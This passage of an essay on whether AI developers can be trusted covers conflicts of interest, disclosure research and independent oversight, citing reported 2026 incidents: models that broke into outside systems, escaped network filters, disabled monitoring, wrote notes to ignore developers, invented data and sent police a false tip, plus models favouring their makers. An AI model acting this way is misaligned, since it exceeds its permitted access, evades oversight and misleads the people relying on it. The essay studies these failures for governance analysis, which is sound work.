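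People who warn about extinction face the same objection. In an online dispute, someone accused the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that openly wants faster AI progress, of motivated reasoning because they could become very rich. Another participant replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. He added that their donors would probably leave if they announced that the risk of extinction was extremely low.

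Their defenders replied that Soares had been an engineer at Microsoft and Google and could earn more by going back to industry. One defender said that a safety researcher at OpenAI starts on $310,000 to $460,000 before shares. Yudkowsky wrote that a donor had given him cryptocurrency, separately from his salary, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He had also changed the institute's direction twice. The first time, in 2001, he told its main funder, who had been paying for an attempt to build powerful AI quickly, that making AI safe might be a problem in its own right.

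A co-founder of Mechanize defended himself similarly, saying that he had expressed doubts about AI risk hundreds of times before he thought of starting a company, and that he could have kept quiet if he had wanted only to profit. Another participant pointed out that this answers a charge of lying well, but a charge of self-deception less well, since people will give up a lot to keep believing a flattering story about themselves. The same objection could apply to Yudkowsky, although telling a funder something unwelcome is better evidence than most people can offer.

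Comparing the sums of money reveals less about who is biased than both sides seemed to think. In experiments by Don Moore and his co-workers, advising one side was enough to bias people's private valuations, and differences in pay had no clear effect. Someone who has warned about AI for twenty years has taken a side as much as any founder has, and may be biased by it too.

If we discount everybody's testimony, we are left with the arguments and whatever results other people can reproduce. The truth need not lie halfway between the two camps. Developers lose more from this discount than their critics do, because their most important claims concern models that only they have examined, while the critics mostly argue from public evidence. But critics sometimes rely on testimony too, such as a former employee's account of a meeting, and we should discount that equally.

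We would also still have to decide what to do, and distrusting both sides doesn't automatically favour caution or speed. The director in the earlier example should have launched only if the risk was below 1%. Suppose the public evidence shows only that the risk is between 0.5% and 4%, with every figure equally likely. The average is 2.25%, so the public should want her to wait. If an early launch were worth three times as much to the public, the limit would be 3% and she should go ahead.

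### What trustworthiness requires

Few people can inspect an AI model themselves, so most of us will have to rely on somebody's word. Philosophers have tried to say when that is reasonable.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could rely on his habits to set their clocks, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in one day. For Baier, trusting someone means putting something you care about in their power and counting on their good will towards you. It also means giving them discretion, which they can misuse without ill will. In her example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He means well, but he has gone beyond what the parents trusted him to do. A developer who decides on everyone's behalf that the world would be better with a superintelligence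 in it could be making the same mistake.

Russell Hardin's account of trust, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), relies less on good will. He thought that I trust you when I believe you have an interest in taking my interests seriously, usually because you want our relationship to continue. He called this "encapsulated interest", since your interests then include mine. Hardin illustrated it with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. For years, a lieutenant colonel secretly lends army money to a merchant, who trades with it and returns it with a profit. When the officer is about to lose his post and asks for the last loan back, the merchant says he never received any money.

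Hardin's theory gives people a fairly good reason to rely on AI developers for now, because developers need customers, staff and governments to go on dealing with them. The theory also suggests that this reason would disappear if a developer expected its next machine to free it from needing any of these people, since it would then have no future dealings with them to protect.

Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, thinks people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, and that it is a mistake to aim for more trust in general. In a later talk she said that this means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. Her example was a schoolteacher she knew, whom she would trust to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

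Good intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthiness in O'Neill's sense. A pilot who despises her passengers will still try to land safely, because she is on the plane and wants to keep her licence. The builders of a superintelligence would also be in danger if it went wrong, but this protects everyone else only to the extent that the builders believe it might. The director who sincerely read a 2% risk as 0.8% had good intentions and was honest about what she believed, but she wasn't competent to judge the risk.

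### Claims that outsiders can check

Outsiders would have less need to know developers' motives if they could check what developers tell them. Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors made this case in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They thought statements of ethical principle were not enough, and wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which other people can test against evidence. They suggested ten ways to make this easier, including outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, a shared record of incidents and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. For example, if a company says it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power, a reliable log from the chips can show whether that is true, regardless of the chief executive's motives.

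The claims that matter most are hard for outsiders to check. No log can show that a model will behave well in a situation it has never encountered. Publishing a precise number may not help either. In late 2026 OpenAI released figures for how well its successive models predict text, and offered them as a possible yardstick for the industry. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

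A "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that something is safe enough, falls between a checkable claim and a bare assurance. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring safety documents before a company continues any major run of reinforcement learning, though OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. The main advantage of safety cases for an outsider is that the developer has to write down its assumptions, and one of OpenAI's had failed eight days before the paper was published.

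### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, gave two reasons for the first pause. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It reported "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

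A pause is strong evidence of care only if a less careful company would probably not have paused. A company that cared only about its reputation might well have paused too after a public break-in. Suppose careful developers would pause in that position 90% of the time, and developers concerned only with their reputation 60% of the time. Someone who had thought OpenAI equally likely to be either kind should then be only 60% confident that it is careful.

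The second pause is somewhat better evidence. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the internet, which OpenAI's safety case had assumed it couldn't do. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company stopped the run, said it would not resume training that model, and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days. This time no break-in at another company had forced OpenAI to act. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into OpenAI that same month, so the company still had reason to look careful.

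The incident also tested one of OpenAI's assurances. In August the company had said that staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was a false alarm. In September the monitoring worked and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, which left staff confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If this alert was of the highest priority, as an escape to the internet presumably would be, the August procedure had failed within five weeks. That failure can be explained without greed or ambition, and OpenAI's sincerity didn't make the people relying on the procedure any safer.

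OpenAI has since changed its system. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards from training to release, including a central control that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, frontier models now train without access to the live internet, and OpenAI accepts that its safety cases will slow down releases. These are sensible repairs, but the 35 seconds start when someone gives the instruction, and in September people weren't sure whether to give it.

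Both pauses show that OpenAI can stop important work for a week or two when it sees a problem, but nothing in 2026 tested whether it would stop for two years. A pause also can't reveal much about self-deception, because a director who underestimates risks will still pause for the dangers she notices and continue despite the ones she has explained away. The company's statement that pausing hurt its competitive position is plausible, but we have only its word for this unless the outside evaluators it began admitting in November can check it.

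### Twenty-seven incidents out of eighty

OpenAI also began to report more of its own failures. On 16 September it disclosed six incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). One model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore messages from its developers. Another searched public code for leaked passwords to online services and invented earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. The earliest incident dated from the previous October, about eleven months before the public heard of it. OpenAI promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve.

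Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed". Someone eager to build AI has a motive to play down its dangers, so this warning deserves more belief than a reassurance from Chen would.

But a developer's credible admission of some failures doesn't show that it has disclosed them all. In November Bonta sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and had told the public about only 27 of those incidents. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it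 knew about.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out one company over a problem every major developer had found, and that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it. No court has ruled on the allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 were cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the unpublished ones may have been trivial or still under investigation.

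If the figures are right, the public saw no more than about a third of the incidents. OpenAI could have described each of the 27 accurately and still left people with a false idea of how often it loses control. But the state's complaint also uses OpenAI's own published findings against it, including its discovery that agents inside the company could switch off monitoring. A rival that searched less hard for failures, or published nothing, would have given the state less to quote. Ranking developers by the number of failures they admit therefore rewards those that investigate or disclose less.

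### Anthropic's false tip

Anthropic started looking for similar failures only after OpenAI had announced its own. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic wrote that it began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It published the results a week later. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the company had gone about three months without noticing them.

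On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

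Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days before the police were called. That delay was a failure of competence, because the company was running a model on real websites without checking closely what it did there. The remaining nine days bear more on the company's candour. Anthropic may have spent them finding out what had happened, but it is hard to see why it couldn't have given the police a brief warning first.

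Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes this and other cases, some involving US government websites, and judges that they had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic was assessing its own mistakes and had an interest in the conclusion. In the case of the false tip, the police independently supported that assessment, saying the message was marked as spam and never reached homicide detectives. But a spam filter in Philadelphia stopped the message, rather than anything Anthropic did.

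On the same day, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. If the government enforces this, the public should learn more about failures, but each report will reveal less about the company's character because the company will have been required to make it.

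Anthropic has also corrected one of its own assurances. It had run 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters switched off, and in a later safety report it revised an earlier one that had put a risk at "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Publishing the correction was honest, but people who had relied on the first report had relied on a mistake they could not have found themselves.

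There is less reason to trust Anthropic to keep a promise when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. The company had earlier amended a core safety commitment as competition grew. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Khlaaf was judging the company's motive, and it may have had good reasons for the change. But if a developer can rewrite a commitment when rivals catch up, the commitment gives outsiders little protection when they most need it.

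A sacrifice that no scandal had prompted would be a better sign. Anthropic says it delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and that it decided this independently of any security incident. If that is true, the delay is stronger evidence of restraint than a pause after a break-in would be. Outsiders would still need to know what Anthropic had planned to train in those weeks, and whether it had the computers ready.

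## Conflict-of-interest rules and whether they can reach ambition

Nobody outside a company can measure how badly its director wants to be first. Nor can outsiders measure how much money sways a doctor, so medicine's conflict-of-interest rules depend on her financial situation rather than her state of mind. If she owns shares in the company whose drug she is testing, the rules apply to her however honest she is.

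Institutions have five main tools, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. Disclosure means the doctor tells people about her shares and carries on. Management means her hospital limits her role or has someone check her work. Recusal means she withdraws from decisions that could affect the shares, and divestment means she sells them. Prohibition means nobody who holds such shares may run the trial.

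All five change something outside her mind, such as what other people know or what she owns. This makes them well suited to dealing with financial interests, but it is also the reason to doubt that they can do much about ambition.

### Jesse Gelsinger's consent form

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused a modified virus into the artery that supplied his liver. He had a fairly mild form of a rare disorder that stops the liver from clearing ammonia. The trial tested safety, and nobody expected it to benefit him. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes his death as the first that doctors attributed directly to gene transfer.

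James Wilson, who directed the institute behind the trial, had helped found Genovo, a company with the right to market his discoveries. He and his family held 30% of it, the university held 3.2%, and Genovo gave the institute more than $4 million a year.

In 1995 the university's conflict-of-interest committee asked how Wilson could avoid being conflicted in decisions that affected Genovo. The draft minutes of one meeting also include the question of how he and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final version does not. The committee chose to manage the conflict by having Wilson's shares made non-voting and barring him from the company's scientific advisory board. The trial's consent form also disclosed, in one sentence, that Wilson, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in a successful outcome. Few consent forms included such a disclosure at the time,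 but this one didn't give the size of the interest.

These measures reduced Wilson's control over Genovo but not his financial stake in the result, since a non-voting share gains as much from a successful trial as a voting one. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, he received stock valued at about $13.5 million. *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger*, a later article on money and prestige in the case, notes that Wilson disputes that figure and says he made far less.

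It is still unclear whether money affected the trial. Wilson denied that it had, according to Distillations, and said that nobody could have predicted such a bad reaction. The university said he had no part in recruiting or treating patients, although he was closely involved in designing the trial and analysing its results. The Food and Drug Administration cited six violations of federal rules, and the researchers and their institutions reached civil settlements with the government in 2005. Jesse's father wrote in *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent* that the university's committee had basically ignored the conflicts, that this led to "a blindness on the part of all parties", and that "these were not bad men".

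If he is right, they resemble the director who sincerely reads a 2% risk as 0.8%. Owning shares is only one possible cause of such blindness. Wilson was among the best-known researchers in a field that had promised a great deal and cured hardly anyone, so he would have had a strong reason to want the trial to succeed even if he had never owned a share, and the committee did nothing to address that.

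Medicine then moved towards the stronger tools. The bioethicist Art Caplan had been in Wilson's department and had favoured enrolling adults like Gelsinger. He said in WHYY's *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still* that researchers now know they should not own equity. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), an influential American report, called disclosure "essential but insufficient". It advised that people with a significant financial interest in the outcome of a human trial should generally not run it, unless their expertise is essential.

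The committee that wrote it included Dennis Thompson, and Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* shows that the committee adopted his broad list of secondary interests. But it wrote its rules for financial interests, because it saw these as the heart of the public debate. Many other official rules also leave out non-financial interests. *Beyond Money*, a 2020 article, points out that the conflict rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the guidance of Britain's General Medical Council dealt only with financial conflicts.

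### When disclosure makes the advice worse

Disclosure is the easiest of the five tools to apply to ambition, because anyone can admit to wanting something. It is also the most popular. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found it in virtually every conflict-of-interest policy. The journalist James Surowiecki said it was popular because it "requires no substantive change".

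Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosing a conflict of interest protects the people who receive advice. Students guessed the value of six jars of coins, each worth between $10 and $30, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. They earned more for accurate guesses. Each received advice from another student, who had examined the jar closely and knew the range of values. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was too high, and in half of these cases the guesser saw this disclosed in large bold type under the advice.

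The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the results for the 147 students:

| Adviser's pay rose with | Average advice | Advice minus adviser's own private estimate | Average error in the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses (disclosed) | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 |
| High guesses (not disclosed) | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 |
| High guesses (disclosed) | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 |

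Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons. An adviser may feel free to exaggerate once the guesser has been warned, which they call moral licensing. Or she may inflate her advice because she expects the guesser to discount it. Guessers who were warned did seem to discount the advice more, but by less than $2.50, while the advice had risen by $4. Their guesses were about 30% further from the truth than those of guessers who weren't warned.

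Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. Nearly everyone underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. A second study avoided this problem by using four real houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested an average of $236,137 when the conflict stayed hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting.

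Sunita Sah repeated the house study in 2019 and again found that disclosure made advisers more biased. She found little or no effect on the estimates of the people they advised, although in the combined data from both studies those people ended up with less money. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), however, found that disclosing advisers' interests neither hurts nor helps. Several experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect, when clients can punish them, or when a professional norm tells them to put the client first.

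Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure worked in those experiments because the advisers were plainly lying. They often knew the narrow range in which the true value lay and gave advice outside it, so a client could catch them. A doctor who prescribes too many opioids, however, can usually believe, or at least claim, that the patient needed them. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the distinction is sound, and it weakens the case for disclosure in AI. When the evidence allows any estimate of a risk from 0.5% to 4%, nobody can show that a director who chose 0.8% was being dishonest.

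The most useful result for policy is that advisers who can refuse a conflict of interest are more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose between a payment that rewarded accuracy and a larger one that rewarded misleading the client. Without disclosure, 63% took the conflicted payment. With mandatory disclosure, 33% did, and the average advice became much more accurate. In a further experiment with university alumni, the figures were 39% and 16%.

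Disclosure seems to work best as a deterrent. An AI researcher who must publish her outside income may decline a consulting fee from a chip maker, but if she must publish that she longs to build a superintelligence, she can't just stop wanting to. She may even feel freer to exaggerate because she has told readers about her bias.

### Is ambition a conflict of interest at all?

In 2005 a Scottish judge decided a smoker's case against Imperial Tobacco. The company had paid its expert witnesses handsomely, while the experts on the other side had worked for nothing. The judge thought the unpaid experts were more biased, because they had given their careers to the cause.

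Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, warn that if scientists' beliefs, training and hopes all count as conflicts of interest, then every scientist has one, and a tobacco company's money begins to look ordinary. They propose three tests for telling a conflict from an interest: a person can in principle get rid of a conflict, for example by selling shares; it pushes judgement in a predictable direction; and its influence can spread well beyond one person, as when an industry sponsors a whole body of research. In their view, the desire for fame fails these tests, partly because a scientist can become famous on either side of a question.

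They also fear that powerful people would misuse a wider rule. In an analysis of the Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, every time an expert stood aside because of "intellectual conflicts of interest", the decision that followed favoured industry. No expert had stood aside for having supported a product. An AI company could likewise use a rule against strong prior views to exclude its critics.

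Most people who write about non-financial interests consider them conflicts of interest. Bauer, Orchard and colleagues (2025), in *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research*, examined 206 articles and found that 96% took this view. Rosenberg (2016), in *Get the Consent*, wrote that such conflicts are often unavoidable and "no less important" than financial ones. The 96% is weaker support than it looks, because nearly half of the articles were editorials, letters and other commentary, and people who don't think a problem is real seldom write about it. Better evidence comes from psychotherapy trials, where researchers' attachment to a treatment predicts how well it performs.

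Bauer and colleagues also report that the people with the fewest such interests tend to be those who know least about the subject, which is a problem for anyone drafting a rule. A panel of people who had never cared whether anyone built a superintelligence might be neutral but unable to interpret the test results.

By Bero and Grundy's second and third tests, an AI founder's ambition looks like a conflict of interest, unlike a professor's. A professor can win fame by attacking a theory or defending it, but in a company built to reach superintelligence first, the wish to be first nearly always favours launching sooner. The scope also differs, because a founder with billions of dollars and thousands of employees spreads his hopes as widely as any sponsor.

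Ambition fails the first test, because a founder can sell his shares but cannot get rid of his wish to be first. But that test is about whether a remedy exists, and a bias can exist without one. Bero and Grundy accept that personal relationships can be conflicts, although few people would end a marriage to remove one. When spouses work in the same laboratory, the usual rule is that neither may supervise the other, so someone else judges their work. Similarly, someone other than the builder could judge a model.

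### Shares, side investments and FrontierMath

AI companies could adopt medicine's rules on financial conflicts of interest now, but mostly haven't. Staff at the leading developers usually receive part of their pay in shares, so the people who assess a model's dangers get richer if it sells. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the Musk trial. A hospital that followed the Institute of Medicine's advice would not let a doctor with even a $3 million stake in a drug company run a trial of its drug, unless nobody else could do it.

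Giving the money away is a partial remedy. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. A founder who keeps a fifth of $10 billion still has $2 billion that depends on the company's success, and deciding where the other $8 billion goes also brings status.

Altman's case shows that attachment to the work can remain when someone holds no shares. He told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. That answer comes close to fully satisfying a rule about money, but the love he described is exactly what concerns a critic who worries about people loving the work too much.

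The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that Altman held stakes in more than 400 companies, some of which did business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, replied that Altman had followed the company's policies and been open about his holdings. In April 2025, Altman stepped down as chairman of Oklo, a nuclear power company that hoped to sell electricity to AI developers, to avoid a conflict of interest if it dealt with OpenAI. Leaving the board meant he would not represent both companies in a negotiation, but he would still have a financial interest in the outcome unless he also sold his Oklo shares.

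The people who test AI models can have conflicts of interest too. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch revealed the funding only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had passed 2%.

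The dispute began in January 2025, when an Epoch contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, answered that Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have bargained harder. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch was holding some back as a check. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, it scored about 10%. OpenAI's December test had used a different version of o3, a different amount of computing power and a different set of problems, so the gap between the two scores is not evidence of cheating.

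Epoch used two of the five tools, management and disclosure. The held-back problems were a good form of management, since they could expose a model that had memorised the rest. The disclosure came too late for the contributors, who might have refused to take part if they had known. Sah and Loewenstein's results suggest that timing also matters to the tester. If Epoch had known from the start that it would have to name its funder at once, it would have had a stronger reason to refuse the secrecy clause, or the money.

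The European Union has stricter rules for the scientific panel that advises it under the AI Act. The panel helps officials oversee the most capable models and can alert them to serious risks. A regulation of March 2025 allows up to 60 members. They must be independent of every provider of AI systems, publish a declaration of their interests, and take instructions from nobody. These rules combine disclosure with something close to a ban on ties to providers. They deal well with salaries and contracts, but a professor who had dreamed of superintelligence since childhood could still join if they had never taken a company's money.

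### Loyalty to users, and loyalty to the maker

Some lawyers and philosophers would impose a general duty instead of listing forbidden interests. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a guardian, holds power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of AI assistants owe their users the four traditional fiduciary duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, users can't inspect or correct it, and over months they come to rely on it. For Lange, this becomes a fiduciary relationship because the developer has designed the product to present itself as acting for the user.

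A developer could breach a duty of loyalty without harming anyone. If it trained an assistant to keep people talking because that raised revenue, it would have a conflict of loyalty even if every user enjoyed the conversation.

In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier, similar proposal for social media companies, arguing that the companies' directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests conflict with those of users. Lange's version is also too narrow here, because he argues for duties to users, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. Loyalty to users might even favour an early launch if they wanted the new model.

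OpenAI's 2018 charter declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff. It isn't clear who could have enforced this. Beneficiaries can sue a disloyal trustee, and a court can make the trustee hand over the profit, but that remedy can't work against a founder whose reward is having been the first to build the machine.

Developers' interests can also appear in their products. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether AI models play down the controversies of the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts, and had other AI models grade how favourable the answers were. They then measured how much more favourable each company's models were about their own maker than about the others, adjusting for how bad each story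 was and how favourable each model was in general. A score of 1 would mean complete favouritism, and 0 would mean none.

| Company | Favouritism towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | None detected |

The effects are small on that scale, though no usable model could come near 1. In one test, Finke and Casper gave xAI's model Grok a blog post about how Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a political question, and asked it how they should change their dealings with xAI. Grok answered that they didn't need to change anything and that xAI's quick response was a point in its favour.

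Finke and Casper could not tell why this happens. A company might train for it deliberately or cause it by accident, for instance by training on its employees' writing, or the tendency might have emerged in the model without anyone intending it. At all four companies the newest model was the least biased, which may reflect progress or newer models' better ability to recognise a test. A reader who asks a company's chatbot whether that company is trustworthy would do well to ask a rival's too.

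The same study hints that concealing whose work is being judged may reduce bias. The models that graded the answers also came from these companies, but they were not told which company's model had written each answer, and Finke and Casper found no sign that they favoured their makers.

### What a rule for ambition could look like

Even if a rule can't remove a researcher's desire to build a maximally intelligent machine, it can keep that researcher from making the decisions the desire would distort. The simplest such rule bars the people who build a model from deciding whether to release it. Large drug trials have long had a similar separation, with a committee of outside experts that reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. In 2024, OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay launches.

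Giving the launch decision to someone else is not enough if that person relies on the same biased estimate. Suppose the director who reads a 2% risk as 0.8% hands the decision to a colleague with no wish to be first. If the colleague receives only the 0.8% figure, she will compare it with the 1% limit and approve the launch. She needs to see the test results themselves, or an estimate from people who did not build the model. Those people should not have spent the previous year on the project either, since law students became biased within about 40 minutes of learning which side they were on.

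If nobody is neutral, a company could have two teams with opposing biases present the same evidence to the decision maker, one arguing for release and the other for delay. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discount biased advice better when they see it directly beside unbiased advice. Hearing two biased teams is a weaker version of this, but their disagreement would at least show the decision maker how much the evidence leaves open to interpretation. Bero and Grundy similarly recommend that panels awarding research grants include members with contrasting opinions, who write down at the start how their backgrounds might affect their choices.

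Companies could also reward ambitious people for stopping. The director who values being first at 20 units launches at any risk below 3%, while the public's limit is 1%. If a well-founded decision to stop also earned her 20 units of credit, the two would cancel out and her limit would return to 1%. The reward has to be about the right size, because at 30 units she would have nothing to gain from launching even a perfectly safe model.

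This could also help the self-deceiving director, provided she knew about the reward before she saw the tests. She misreads evidence because she hopes for one answer, and she would have less reason to hope for it if the other answer also brought her honour.

Astro Teller, the head of Alphabet's research laboratory X, said in a 2016 talk that the laboratory had paid bonuses to everyone on teams that ended their own projects. Those projects were mostly unpromising rather than dangerous, and it is easier to stop a project that is failing than one that is succeeding. The Future of Life Institute gives an award for averting disasters. In 2018 it honoured the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who had treated a missile warning as a false alarm. Petrov had died the year before, but the award may still encourage others. No leading AI developer is known to offer its staff a comparable reward for halting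 a model that works.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before it did. This rule directly targets the wish to be first, because a founder who meant it would have to be ready to lose. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was close enough and careful enough, and people who want to win tend to underrate their rivals on both points. An outside panel could make that judgement instead.

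All of these rules depend on who appoints the people who apply them. A chief executive who can choose and dismiss the head of the release committee can fill the post with someone who wants to build the machine as much as she does, and she may think she has picked the best-qualified candidate.

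## Independent oversight of developers

If a chief executive's judgement may be distorted, oversight must provide three things that she can't. Overseers need access to the facts, because a colleague who sees only the director's estimate of 0.8% will approve the launch as readily as she did. They must not depend on the developer for rewards, because people who work for one side soon interpret the evidence in its favour. They also need the power to delay or stop a launch, because a director who sincerely thinks the risk is low will dismiss a warning as mistaken.

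Strictly speaking, independent oversight means scrutiny by people whom the developer does not choose, does not pay and cannot dismiss. Hardly any arrangement for AI meets that standard, so it is more useful to ask which of the three conditions each one fails to meet.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on financially independent oversight comes from factory audits. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

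Researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing audit system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for being accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The repeat readings put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The biggest cuts came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

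The audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully where the plant did not choose and pay them, so the reform did not work by finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging for AI safety, because changing who pays an evaluator is easier than measuring anyone's character.

Random assignment and central payment would carry over to AI fairly easily. A public body could collect fees from every developer and assign evaluators at random, and a second team could repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests. Paying evaluators for accuracy is harder to copy, because nobody can measure the probability that a model will escape its developer's control the way a technician can recheck a chimney's emissions with a second probe. Rechecking would work for narrower claims, such as whether a model can break into a particular piece of software.

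There are also only a handful of leading developers and not many more competent evaluators, so even an evaluator chosen at random would evaluate the same companies repeatedly and might hope for a job at one of them. Because the experimenters changed several things at once, a legislator can't tell from their results which changes she could safely leave out.

### Boards and trusts

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. Its non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have opposed the change in court, but they agreed not to on certain conditions.

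The company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. The foundation's safety and security committee can demand precautions, up to halting a release, even when the release is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings.

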